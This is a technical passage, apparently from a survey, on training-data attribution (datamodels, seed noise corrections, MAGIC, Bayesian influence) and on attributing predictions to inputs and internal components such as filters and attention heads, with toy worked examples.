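Training more networks on each subset would reduce the noise from individual training runs, but with a fixed budget it would mean using fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, using a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904.

1. Train at least two networks on each subset, with independent seeds.
2. For each subset, compute the average output and the variance between its networks.
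3. Average these variances over the subsets to estimate σ_ε².
4. Take the variance of the subset averages and subtract σ_ε²/R, which leaves an estimate of σ_F².
5. Compute the correlation with this smaller variance in place of the observed one.

For example, if two runs per subset gave a correlation of 0.30 on CIFAR-10, the corrected value would be 0.30 × √(1 + 3.43/2) ≈ 0.49.

Vary and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate falls as 1/√N, where N is the total number of training runs. Their bound for plain averaging falls only as 1/∛N, even with the best division of runs between subsets and seeds. By these rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs with the correction and 1,000 times as many without it. In their experiments, the correction with two runs per subset matched the accuracy of the usual five-run score with between a fifth and half as many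 retrainings. On CIFAR-10, it also removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs.

A rank correlation computed from M subsets is also biased. On average it is off by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of subsets the two rankings put in the same order. Because τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, the bias usually pulls the estimate toward zero. If ρ is 0.50 and τ is 0.35, for example, ten subsets will give about 0.46 on average. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this bias removed were as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

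These savings apply to grading a method over many inputs. The scores in the comparison of 32 subsets with 96 were averaged over 2,000 test images, and each subset's outputs were averaged over 40 networks. For a single photograph, a correlation over 32 subsets is too imprecise for most purposes, with a standard error of up to about 0.18.

The correction also does not make any individual network more predictable. The corrected score measures how well a method recovers the average effect of the data. Judging how well the method will predict the next network someone trains requires the uncorrected correlation with single runs, which for CIFAR-10 could not exceed about 0.48 even if the method were perfect.

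### When the average stays the same

The amount of noise, which we have so far averaged away or subtracted, can itself depend on the data. Suppose four networks trained with a certain picture give the cow photograph margins of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four trained without it give −2, 1, 3 and 6. Both groups average 2, so the picture's average influence is zero. But all the networks trained with the picture recognise the cow, while the one with a margin of −2 does not.

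Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define the distributional influence of a training example z as

Δ(P_D, P_{D without z}),

where P_D is the distribution of the output over training runs on the dataset D, and Δ is some measure of the difference between two distributions. If Δ is the difference of the means, the result is the ordinary average influence. One can also use the change in variance, which is 8 in the cow example (from 0.5 to 8.5). A more general choice is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For two groups of equal size, one sorts both, pairs them off and takes the root mean square of the gaps. The gaps here are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the distance is √5, or about 2.2.

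They illustrate this with a regression task in which networks learn a curve through a set of points. The 30th training point had the most influence on the prediction at one test position when they measured influence by the change in the mean, but the 31st had the most when they used the Wasserstein distance. Removing the 31st point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the networks disagree much more. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they also predicted that removing certain training images would change the variance of an output a lot but its mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

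To see how often the criteria disagree, they removed a random tenth of the data 20 times, trained 50 networks on each reduced dataset, and ranked the 20 removals by their influence. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared only 8% of their members on a concrete-strength dataset and 11% on MNIST. Two unrelated rankings would share 10% on average. Part of the disagreement may be estimation error, since a variance calculated from 50 networks has a standard error of about 20% when the outputs are roughly normal. The mean and the Wasserstein distance agreed much better, with overlaps of 47% and 54%.

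An investigator who asks why a network gave an unreliable answer may care more about how much the answer varies between training runs than about its average. A training image that makes the answer depend on the random seed helps explain why the training procedure gives inconsistent answers, even if the image's datamodel score is zero.

### Single examples against the noise

Researchers first encountered this problem when studying single training examples, where the effect of the data is smallest. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared the effect of removing one image with the variation between training runs. They used very small datasets, one with 150 images of three different digits and one with 500 images from CIFAR-10, so that they could examine every pairing of a training image with a test image. For each pair,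 they used a t-test to check whether removing the training image changed the loss on the test image, based on ten training runs and five late checkpoints from each.

When the starting weights varied between runs, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10. When only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49, so the starting weights contributed more noise. More complex networks had higher p-values. On the digits, with only the batches varying, the average rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer one. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise usually outweighs the influence of a single example, but that a few pairs show a stable effect. They advised researchers to trust attribution scores only for those pairs.

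The value of 0.69 is strangely high, because p-values from a well-calibrated test average 0.5 even when nothing has an effect. A possible reason is that the networks trained with and without an image started from the same weights, but the test compared every network in one group with every network in the other. The test would then count differences between starting weights as noise, although they largely cancel in the average. The general finding doesn't depend on the exact p-values, but they don't reliably show how many examples have a real influence.

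Mlodozeniec and colleagues have since argued that the effects of single examples are "not broken, just noisy". On the concrete dataset, they predicted the effect of removing one example and compared the prediction with actual retraining. The correlation was close to zero with few seeds but approached 90% as the seeds per estimate rose into the hundreds. A correlation near zero can therefore come from too few runs, even when the predictions are good. Nguyen and colleagues had found no correlation between the average effect of retraining and the average score from any method they tested, but the two studies used different data and methods, so the later result doesn't show that the earlier methods would have succeeded with more runs.

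Researchers have also moved from single examples to random subsets in their evaluations. The subsets have larger effects, and researchers can now estimate the noise and correct for it. The advice to check the variance before trusting a score still applies when comparing runs with different seeds.

### How many runs, and what to report

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect compared with the spread between seeds, σ_ε. An 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between the average outputs for two datasets, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 16(σ_ε/δ)² independent runs on each dataset. That is 16 runs for an effect as large as the seed spread, 63 for one half as large and nearly 1,600 for one a tenth as large. A pilot with a few seeds is worth running first to get a rough estimate of σ_ε.

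Applying the correction to an LDS requires at least two runs per subset. Beyond that, adding subsets is usually better than adding seeds. Park and colleagues suggest that 100 to 500 trained models are enough when the score is an average over many test examples. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, used 400 retrainings of GPT-2 to score several methods on 50 test items.

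A report should give an interval for the average and, separately, the range of individual runs. In the earlier example, removing 150 pictures lowered the average margin to −0.5. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 and the researcher has trained 100 networks. The 95% confidence interval for the average margin runs from about −0.8 to −0.2, so the networks clearly fail on average. But if the margins are normally distributed, 95% of individual networks fall between about −3.4 and 2.4, and 37% still recognise the cow. More runs would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the range of individual networks.

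An interval is valid only if its sample size is the number of independent training runs. Test images don't count as separate runs, since one unusual run can shift the output on all of them at once, and neither do several checkpoints from one run. *Tensor Network Datamodels* reports this carefully. One of its experiments averages ten sequences within each of two learner seeds, and the paper states that the results represent two seeds "rather than twenty independent training replications". Researchers who resample their results to get an interval should likewise resample whole subsets or whole runs.

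Some warning signs are easy to check.

- Two groups of runs on identical data differ by about as much as the reported effect.
- The most influential examples change when the researcher splits the runs in half and ranks the examples again in each half.
- The LDS rises steeply as the number of runs per subset increases. A low score from single runs may then reflect noisy training, and says little about the attribution method.
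- The attribution scores are much steadier than the results of retraining. One gradient-based method that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, where actual retraining had 0.33. They interpreted this as overconfidence, since a method can give the same score every time and still be wrong about what retraining would do.

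## Moving from the average model to the one that gave the answer

Averaging over seeds removes whatever is peculiar to a single run, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to study. Question B is about the one network that labelled the cow "boat", so the researcher has to keep that network's random choices instead of averaging over them.

### Repeating one run with different data

Ilyas and Engstrom call this problem single-model attribution. The researcher repeats the original run with every random choice kept the same, including the network's starting weights and the order of examples, and changes only the data. To allow changes of any size, Ilyas and Engstrom give each training example i a data weight wᵢ, which multiplies that example's loss during training. In the original run, every data weight is 1. Setting one to 0 removes that example, and setting it to 0.9 makes the example count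 slightly less.

Let f(w) be the "boat" score of the network trained with data weights w. Once the random choices in training are fixed, the same w always gives the same score. This removes the seed noise that limits every datamodel, so perfect prediction is possible in principle.

Repeating a method that measures the effect exactly in one run over many seeds would give the average effect, but the average doesn't reveal the effect in any one run. Suppose that removing forty beach pictures changes the "boat" score by −6, −1, 0 and +3 in four runs, an average of −1. The average would be the same if the score changed by −1 in every run. Someone who knows only the average can't tell whether the pictures raised this network's "boat" score, lowered it or had no effect.

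### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining once with the original seed settles the question for one set of pictures, but there are far too many possible sets to try. The usual shortcut is the influence function, which measures how fast the output changes as a data weight moves away from 1. The mathematical notation for this rate is ∂f/∂wᵢ. If the rate stayed constant, the output for any other data weights would be

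f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1),

where f(1) is the output of the original network, with every data weight at 1. Removing an example changes its data weight by −1. The predicted effect of removing a set is therefore minus the sum of its members' influences.

A very simple learner outputs the average of its data, so given 1, 2 and 6, it outputs 3. The influence of an example x on an average of n numbers is (x − average)/n. For the 6, this is (6 − 3)/3 = 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the output to 2. The output actually falls to 1.5, because the exact effect of removing an example is (x − average)/(n − 1). The error is large here because the 6 is a third of the data, but with 50,000 examples it would be negligible.

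Averaging is a convex problem. The loss has the shape of a single bowl, and training ends at the bottom wherever it starts. An example's influence then depends only on how far the bottom moves when the example counts a little more. If θ* stands for the trained weights and φ for the output, the influence is

∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ*).

The gradient ∇ℓᵢ measures how strongly example i pushes on each weight. The Hessian H measures how sharply the total loss curves in every direction. Multiplying the push by the inverse of H turns it into a movement of the weights, which is smaller where the loss curves more sharply, and ∇φ then turns that movement into a change in output. The calculation doesn't use the path that training took.

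This formula doesn't work for deep networks. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that a deep network's weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so H has no inverse. H is also enormous, with 100 trillion entries for a network of 10 million weights. The loss also has many low points, so the path does matter. Practical methods such as EK-FAC add a constant to the curvature and use a simplified H, but the simplification causes an error that more data can't remove.

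### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the influences from the training run itself. Training is a long sequence of simple calculations, so the chain rule of calculus applies to it.

1. Carry out the training and save enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step.
2. Start at the end, and calculate how the output depends on each weight of the finished network.
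3. Go back one step. Calculate how the data weights of the examples in that step's batch affected the network's weights, and through them the output.
4. Calculate how the output depends on the network's weights before that step, then go back another step and repeat.
5. On reaching the start, add up each example's contributions from all the steps that used it.

In an invented two-step run, a network's single weight θ starts at 0, and each step moves θ halfway towards the current example. The first example is 4, so θ becomes 2. The second is 6, so θ becomes 4, which is the output. We find each example's influence by working backwards from the output. The second example moved θ by 2, so its influence is 2. The first also moved θ by 2, but the second step halves any earlier change, so its influence is only 1. Removing only the first example gives 3, and removing only the second gives 2, as these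 influences predict. Removing both gives 0, but the formula predicts 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The prediction is wrong because it ignores the interaction between the two examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, repeating the run without each one, and comparing the actual loss on a test example with MAGIC's prediction. With a ResNet-9, the rank correlation averaged 0.96 over 50 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model, on examples of instructions and answers, and predicted its loss on 32 exam questions. The correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size without the rescaling that earlier methods needed.

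The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, which are designed to estimate the average over seeds. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 therefore comes partly from the different target and partly from a better calculation.

MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of training data removed grows from 1% to 20%, for the same reason that the formula failed when both examples were missing from the two-step run. Forty beach pictures are far less than 1% of CIFAR-10, but they may interact more strongly than forty random pictures because they are similar. An investigator who blames them should therefore confirm it by actually retraining the model without them. The Gemma-2B result covers only the fine-tuning data, because the model's original training text had already shaped the fixed starting point.

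### Many answers at once

Each answer needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training. For one CIFAR-10 image, the whole calculation takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC take much longer for a single image, but their running time hardly rises with the number of images.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by measuring a limited number of combinations of answers and estimating every answer's influences from the results. They can measure combinations because differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two losses returns the sum of their influences. They choose the combinations with either MAGE, which is designed to reconstruct the whole table of influences, or SPELL, which is designed for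 a high correlation with retraining results for every answer.

The table shows the average rank correlation for 500 test inputs after 1% of the data is removed. The language model is a small GPT-2-style model fine-tuned on short stories.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

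A fifth of the passes thus gives about half the accuracy. That may be acceptable for surveying a whole test set, but explaining one answer takes only a single pass to get its exact influences, so there are no passes to cut.

The same estimate can do well on one of the two aims and badly on the other. With 1,000 images and 500 passes, MAGE reconstructed the table with an overall error of about 0.5%, but its average error for individual images was 45%. A quarter of the images accounted for 99% of the total squared influence, so the overall error barely reflected the errors on the rest.

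### How far the retrained network is the same model

A network retrained with the original seed has the same starting weights and order of examples, but it may still end up very different. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made small changes to a network's weights at various points in training and compared the result with an otherwise identical run. Early in training, even extremely small changes reliably led the two runs to different solutions. This sensitivity fell rapidly as training went on.

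Removing a picture from the first batch is a small change of this kind. Repeating the run without it would produce a definite result, but the new network may differ from the original about as much as one trained with another seed. Saying that the picture caused the mistake is then true but not very informative, because removing almost any other picture from that batch might also have changed the outcome.

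MAGIC doesn't work well in that situation because it needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the influences only slightly. Doubling a small change then roughly doubles its effect. Without smoothness, the effect can swing wildly, and no sum of separate scores will predict it. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though one can often find a similar procedure that is. For Gemma-2B, they added a small constant to the rule that updates the weights, which stopped the gradients from blowing up. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point.

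The second option probably helps because it skips the sensitive early phase, but it also leaves out the influence of the data used in that phase. This omission can be large in short training runs, such as Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 runs, which lasted only about 600 steps.

Smoothing also changes which model the explanation is about. If a company trained its network with a procedure that isn't smooth, an investigator can train a smooth counterpart and calculate the influences in that counterpart exactly. Applying those results to the deployed network requires further evidence, starting with a check that both networks give the answer in question.

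The investigator also needs an accurate record of the original run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies errors that arise when the attribution formula doesn't match the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), batches or learning rate (the step size) actually used. For one method that follows the training path, it reports more accurate rankings at lower learning rates and for steps near the end of the run.

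### Sampling the neighbourhood of one network

Researchers can also study one particular network without repeating its training. They start from the finished weights and make many slightly altered copies that still perform well. Kreer and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. They begin with a copy of the trained network.
2. They move its weights in many small steps, each of which combines a push that lowers the training loss, a pull back towards the original weights, and a random jolt.
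3. Along the way, they record the altered network's loss on each training example and on the input under investigation.
4. They calculate the covariance between the two losses over all the altered copies.

The Bayesian influence of training example i is −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example and φ is now the loss on the cow photograph. The sampling favours copies with a low total loss. Giving example i a small extra weight ε would multiply each copy's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−εℓᵢ), so copies that fit the example well would become more common. If those copies also do well on the photograph, the average loss on the photograph would fall. The change in that average is about −ε Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

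This avoids inverting H, and it agrees with the classical formula to a first approximation where that formula is valid. On CIFAR-10, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC and better than TRAK. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, it did worse than EK-FAC, and Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest Pythia models they tried, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they didn't compare the two methods' predictions because retraining those models would have taken too much compute. The result also depends on the strength of the pull and other settings that define the neighbourhood, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them.

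These covariances describe how networks near the trained one would respond to a change in the data, not how the data affected training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) acknowledges that one can calculate the influence of an example the model hasn't seen yet. Conversely, a picture that steered the run towards this neighbourhood in its first few steps could have a covariance near zero, because all the copies are already in that neighbourhood.

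Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested what happens when training continues. Truong took partly trained networks that were learning a simple arithmetic task, and for 200 steps tripled the setting that keeps weights small, then compared the outcome with undisturbed training. After 500 steps, the effect was highly repeatable for each network, with a reliability of 0.93. But fifteen measurements of the networks' internal state could not convincingly identify which networks from different runs would respond alike. They improved the matching by 16%, and 30% of placebo versions of the measurements did at least as well. This was a single toy task, and none of the measurements came from sampling nearby weights, so the result only suggests that a detailed snapshot may not predict how a network will train.

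### From covariances to internal structure

The same kind of sampling produces the susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues used to study attention heads in a small language model. In place of the loss on an input, they use a quantity that belongs to one component C, such as a head:

φ_C = L(θ) − L(θ*).

Here L is the average loss over the data, and only the weights of head C may differ from their trained values θ*. The susceptibility of C for a word y after a text x is −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L), where ℓ_xy is the loss on y. Negative values suggest that C helps predict y, and positive values suggest that C suppresses it.

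The results form a table with a row for each word in its context and a column for each head. Baker and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in the table. The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer of heads and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings. The induction circuit appeared in the second pattern, which accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. This pattern separated all the heads that earlier studies had assigned to the circuit from the remaining heads.

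This division appeared in all four networks trained with different seeds. That is encouraging, but a division that occurs in only half of training runs would still appear in all four one time in sixteen. The four networks also had the same architecture and training data.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, mapped words, placing those with similar susceptibilities close together, and followed the map through training. In all four runs, the same kinds of word ended up in similar parts of the map, but the networks used different heads for tasks such as induction. The head that does a given task therefore has to be found separately in each network.

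The map also revealed a previously unknown cluster of spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces precede them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network can count spaces, possibly using many heads, but they can't fully explain how. The cluster may also depend on how their software divides text into units.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M and found responses to hundreds of patterns in prose, mathematics and code. These responses are useful suggestions about where to look for a mechanism. But inferring a trained network's internal structure from covariances requires assuming that the distribution of good weights around the network reflects that structure. *Patterning* (2026) calls this assumption a hypothesis.

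### When a model's actions change its later data

So far, "without this example" has meant the same dataset with one example missing. Systems that gather their own data need another definition, because replaying the recorded data can give a different answer from letting the altered system gather new data. Rege lets the system gather new data. He holds everything fixed up to and including the event in question, then averages the change in the final result over the possible futures.

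In an invented case, a program learns to choose between two buttons that both always give a reward, using the learning rule from his example with a step size of 0.5. It starts with a 50% chance of pressing the first button. It presses that button, and the reward raises the chance to 73%. It presses the same button again, and the chance rises to 84%.

- If the researcher cancels the first adjustment and replays the recorded second press, the final chance is 73%. The first reward therefore added 11 percentage points.
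- If the altered program chooses again, it is equally likely to press either button, and the final chance averages 50%. With the first adjustment in place, the average over possible second presses is 70%, so the first reward added 20 points.

Replaying recorded data can't always give the second figure. Rege proves that this is true even when the researcher has the replay results for every possible future and the original probability of each. The researcher can calculate the figure if the system affects its later data only through its choice of actions and the probability of each choice is known. The calculation gives more weight to recorded futures that the altered system would have made more likely, and it requires that the original system could have produced any future the altered one could. The method fails if the system also changes its surroundings in unknown ways.

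Rege counts the later stages of language-model training among the main examples of systems whose outputs affect their later training data. MAGIC holds the later data fixed, so for a model trained partly on its own outputs it would calculate the replay effect, which is the effect of changing earlier data without letting the later data change in response.

### Why a training history doesn't state the mechanism

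A complete record of the network's training, including every update and the exact influence of every picture, would end with the finished weights, which an investigator already has.

The influences don't identify the mechanism either. MAGIC passes through every weight as it works backward through training, but it outputs only one number for each training picture. If forty beach pictures raised the "boat" score by 3, they may have strengthened a unit that responds to sand, strengthened one that responds to the horizon, or weakened one that responds to cows. Any of these could produce the same total, and each would need a different fix.

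*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) separates describing the mechanisms in a trained network from explaining how and why they formed. A training history can help explain how a mechanism formed, and why, once someone has identified it. To find out whether this network relies on the sand or the horizon, a researcher has to experiment on it after training, by changing the photograph or the parts of the network that process it.

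## Changing the inputs and internal parts of the one network

Question C is about a single network after training. Its weights are fixed, so running it twice on the cow photograph gives the same "boat" score, and there is no seed noise to average away. A researcher can change the photograph or the activity inside the network and measure the effect by running the network once more.

### Scoring the parts of an input

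The simplest experiment is to cover part of the photograph and measure how far the "boat" score falls. But covering one part at a time can miss parts when any one of them is enough to keep the score high, so most methods cover many combinations of parts.

LIME removes random pieces of the input and fits a linear formula to the outputs, usually giving more weight to altered copies that stay close to the original. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For a neural network, one sets every input feature to a baseline value, such as 0, and then restores the features one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP is a popular family of methods for estimating these values.

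The toy network P outputs relu(a + b − 1), and the toy network Q outputs relu(a) − relu(a − b). Both output 1 when a and b are 1, and 0 when either is at its baseline of 0. If both start at baseline, restoring a first changes nothing, and restoring b then raises the output from 0 to 1, so b gets all the credit. In the opposite order, a gets all the credit. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so each input gets 0.5 in both networks. A linear formula fitted to the four combinations, equally weighted, also gives each input 0.5. So neither method shows that only Q contains a cancelling unit.

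Changing the baseline can distinguish P from Q. With a baseline of 0.5 for both inputs, each input's Shapley value is 0.5 in P and 0.25 in Q, because the two networks give different outputs for fractional inputs. But no baseline between 0 and 1 can distinguish Q from the third network, R, which outputs relu(b) − relu(b − a), because Q and R give the same outputs throughout that range.

More detailed scores have the same limit. *SPEX* (2025) masks many combinations of words and estimates the effects of both single words and groups. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a group of words has a large effect on a language model, the smaller groups within it usually do too. This let them find the important groups with about a tenth as many runs of the model as SPEX. Such a method can show that a and b matter only together, but it would give this result for P, Q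 and R alike. Butler and colleagues present their work as a step before the study of mechanisms, since it finds which combinations of inputs matter but not how the model computes with them.

### What input scores say about behaviour

Input scores can mislead even about how the output responds to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Both properties hold for SHAP and for integrated gradients, which add up the network's sensitivity to each feature on the way from the baseline to the input.

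An invented case with one feature shows the problem. Completeness alone fixes the feature's score as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One network's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. A second network's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. The feature scores 1 in both networks, but increasing it slightly from the input raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. A loan applicant who took the positive score as advice to increase the feature would be wrong about the second network.

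Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some network has both. So someone who sees only the scores can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising a feature will raise the output, or whether the output depends on that feature.

The theorem assumes that the possible networks include some with simple piecewise linear shapes away from the input, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. It also assumes that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The theorem concerns the worst case, but if the network is known to be linear, the scores are correct, and for very small changes the ordinary gradient is reliable.

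Since worst cases may be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as credit applications, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about scores for whole regions, such as the sand. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear scores for separate features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed.

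Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the network many times to answer it. For example, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing any of ten watermark pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. This method works well for questions about the network's behaviour, but it doesn't explain the mechanism behind that behaviour.

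### Switching off random sets of components

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) study how a network's components combine to produce its output. They point out that the network's own arithmetic is a trivial answer, so they looked for a simpler formula that predicts what happens when someone switches components off. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), follows the same procedure as a datamodel, with components in place of training examples.

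1. Choose an input and a list of components. In an image classifier, these can be convolution filters, small grids of weights that each respond to one local pattern anywhere in the picture.
2. Switch off a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, by setting their weights to zero.
3. Run the network on the input and record its margin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many thousands of times.
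5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the margin from which components were left on. The weight of each component in the formula is its estimated contribution.
6. Switch off new random sets and compare the predicted margins with the actual ones.

Each repetition runs the finished network once and requires no training, so the method can handle far larger networks than datamodels can. Shah and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers.

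| Network and dataset | Components | Share switched off | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.74. Switching off 15% of the filters, more than in the sets used for fitting, lowered it only to 0.68. For the ResNet-50 it was 0.65. The best alternative, which switches off one filter at a time and adds up the effects, reached 0.34.

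A correlation of 0.74 means that the formula accounts for roughly 55% of the variance in the margin. Much of the rest probably comes from interactions between filters, which a sum of separate contributions can't express. Chance in training can't explain it, because the network is fixed. Using too few random sets doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since Shah and colleagues got scores of similar quality with two to five times fewer.

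They also used the scores to repair networks. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the airplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. From ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, they identified 25 filters, about 1% of the total. Switching these off raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on other pictures by at most one percentage point. This is strong evidence that the square affected the network's answer largely through those filters, though it doesn't show what each filter computes or how the filters pass the signal on.

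Shah and colleagues' repairs of single mistakes are weaker evidence about mechanisms. The ResNet-50 had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen "keyboard", and switching off three filters corrected the label. Those filters may have responded to something that looked like keys, or they may have had little to do with the mistake and only held down the score for "ballpoint pen", so that removing them let it rise above the score for "keyboard". Shah and colleagues could correct every error in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. With 22,720 filters to choose from, it may be possible to find a few whose removal fixes almost any error, whatever caused it.

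In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues later applied the method to ten models that answer questions about pictures. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph and looked for the attention heads that carried information from the picture to the answer. Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in one model, no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score. When they instead blocked random groups of heads and fitted a linear formula to the results, the formula explained more than 77% of the variance on average in every model.

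Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking in two ways. Starting with every head blocked, they restored the highest-ranked heads until 80% of the original score returned. They also blocked the highest-ranked heads in the intact model until the score fell below 20%. The second test took many more heads than the first, especially in the larger models. So a small group of heads could produce the answer, but other heads could apparently produce it when that group was blocked.

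### When either component would do

A hypothetical example with two components shows how such redundancy affects the scores. S responds to sand and H to the horizon, and the output is 1 if the network labels the image "boat" and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher switches each component off independently with probability p and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The weight of S is the average output with S on minus the average output with S off.

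- If either component is enough, the output is always 1 with S on. With S off, it is 1 only when H is on, which has probability 1 − p. The weight is 1 − (1 − p) = p.
- If the network needs both, the output is always 0 with S off. With S on, it is 1 only when H is on, so the weight is 1 − p.

The same calculation applies to H.

| Arrangement | Weight of each component | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
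|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | p | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both are needed | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At p = 0.5, the two networks have identical weights although their arrangements are opposites, and only the constant in the formula differs. At p = 0.1, someone comparing the weights would think the components matter nine times as much in one network as in the other, yet switching off both components changes the answer in either network. At p = 0.9, the ratio reverses. Every weight in the table correctly measures a component's average effect in a network with a certain amount of damage, so the weights depend on that amount, much as a datamodel's weights depend on the subset fraction.

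Shah and colleagues switched off 5% or 10% of the components. At those rates, the linear formula would assign a component with one perfect backup only about 5% or 10% of the pair's joint effect. A poor fit can hint at this problem. With 10% switched off, the formula explains 95% of the variance if the network needs both components, but only 18% if either one alone is enough.

Adding an interaction term solves the problem for two components. Let s and h be 1 when S and H are on and 0 when they are off. The output is then exactly s + h − sh if either is enough, and exactly sh if both are needed. The weight on sh is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second, for any p between 0 and 1, exclusive. This is harder in a real network because there are so many possible terms. The 2,306 filters in the CIFAR-10 network form about 2.7 million pairs and 2 billion triples. Butler and colleagues search for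 the important groups without listing them all, and have applied their method to attention heads in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They could remove more heads by accounting for interactions than by using a linear formula.

Backups exist in real networks, including GPT-2 small. Researchers had already worked out how this model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that switching off all three changes the margin of the correct name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Switching off the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

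Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of switching off each remaining head, once in the intact network and once with the three main heads already off. They rank the heads by how much larger the effect is in the second case. In the invented example, switching off H changes nothing while S is on, but changes the output by 1 once S is off. They prove that this change in effect includes every interaction, of any order, between a head and the removed group, so they don't have to list the interactions.

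Their ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score they tried that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time. When they instead removed groups of three other heads that disturbed the network about as much, the backups no longer stood out. The test somewhat favours their method, because earlier researchers had identified the eight known backups by a similar before-and-after comparison. The method also requires a researcher to know in advance which components to remove.

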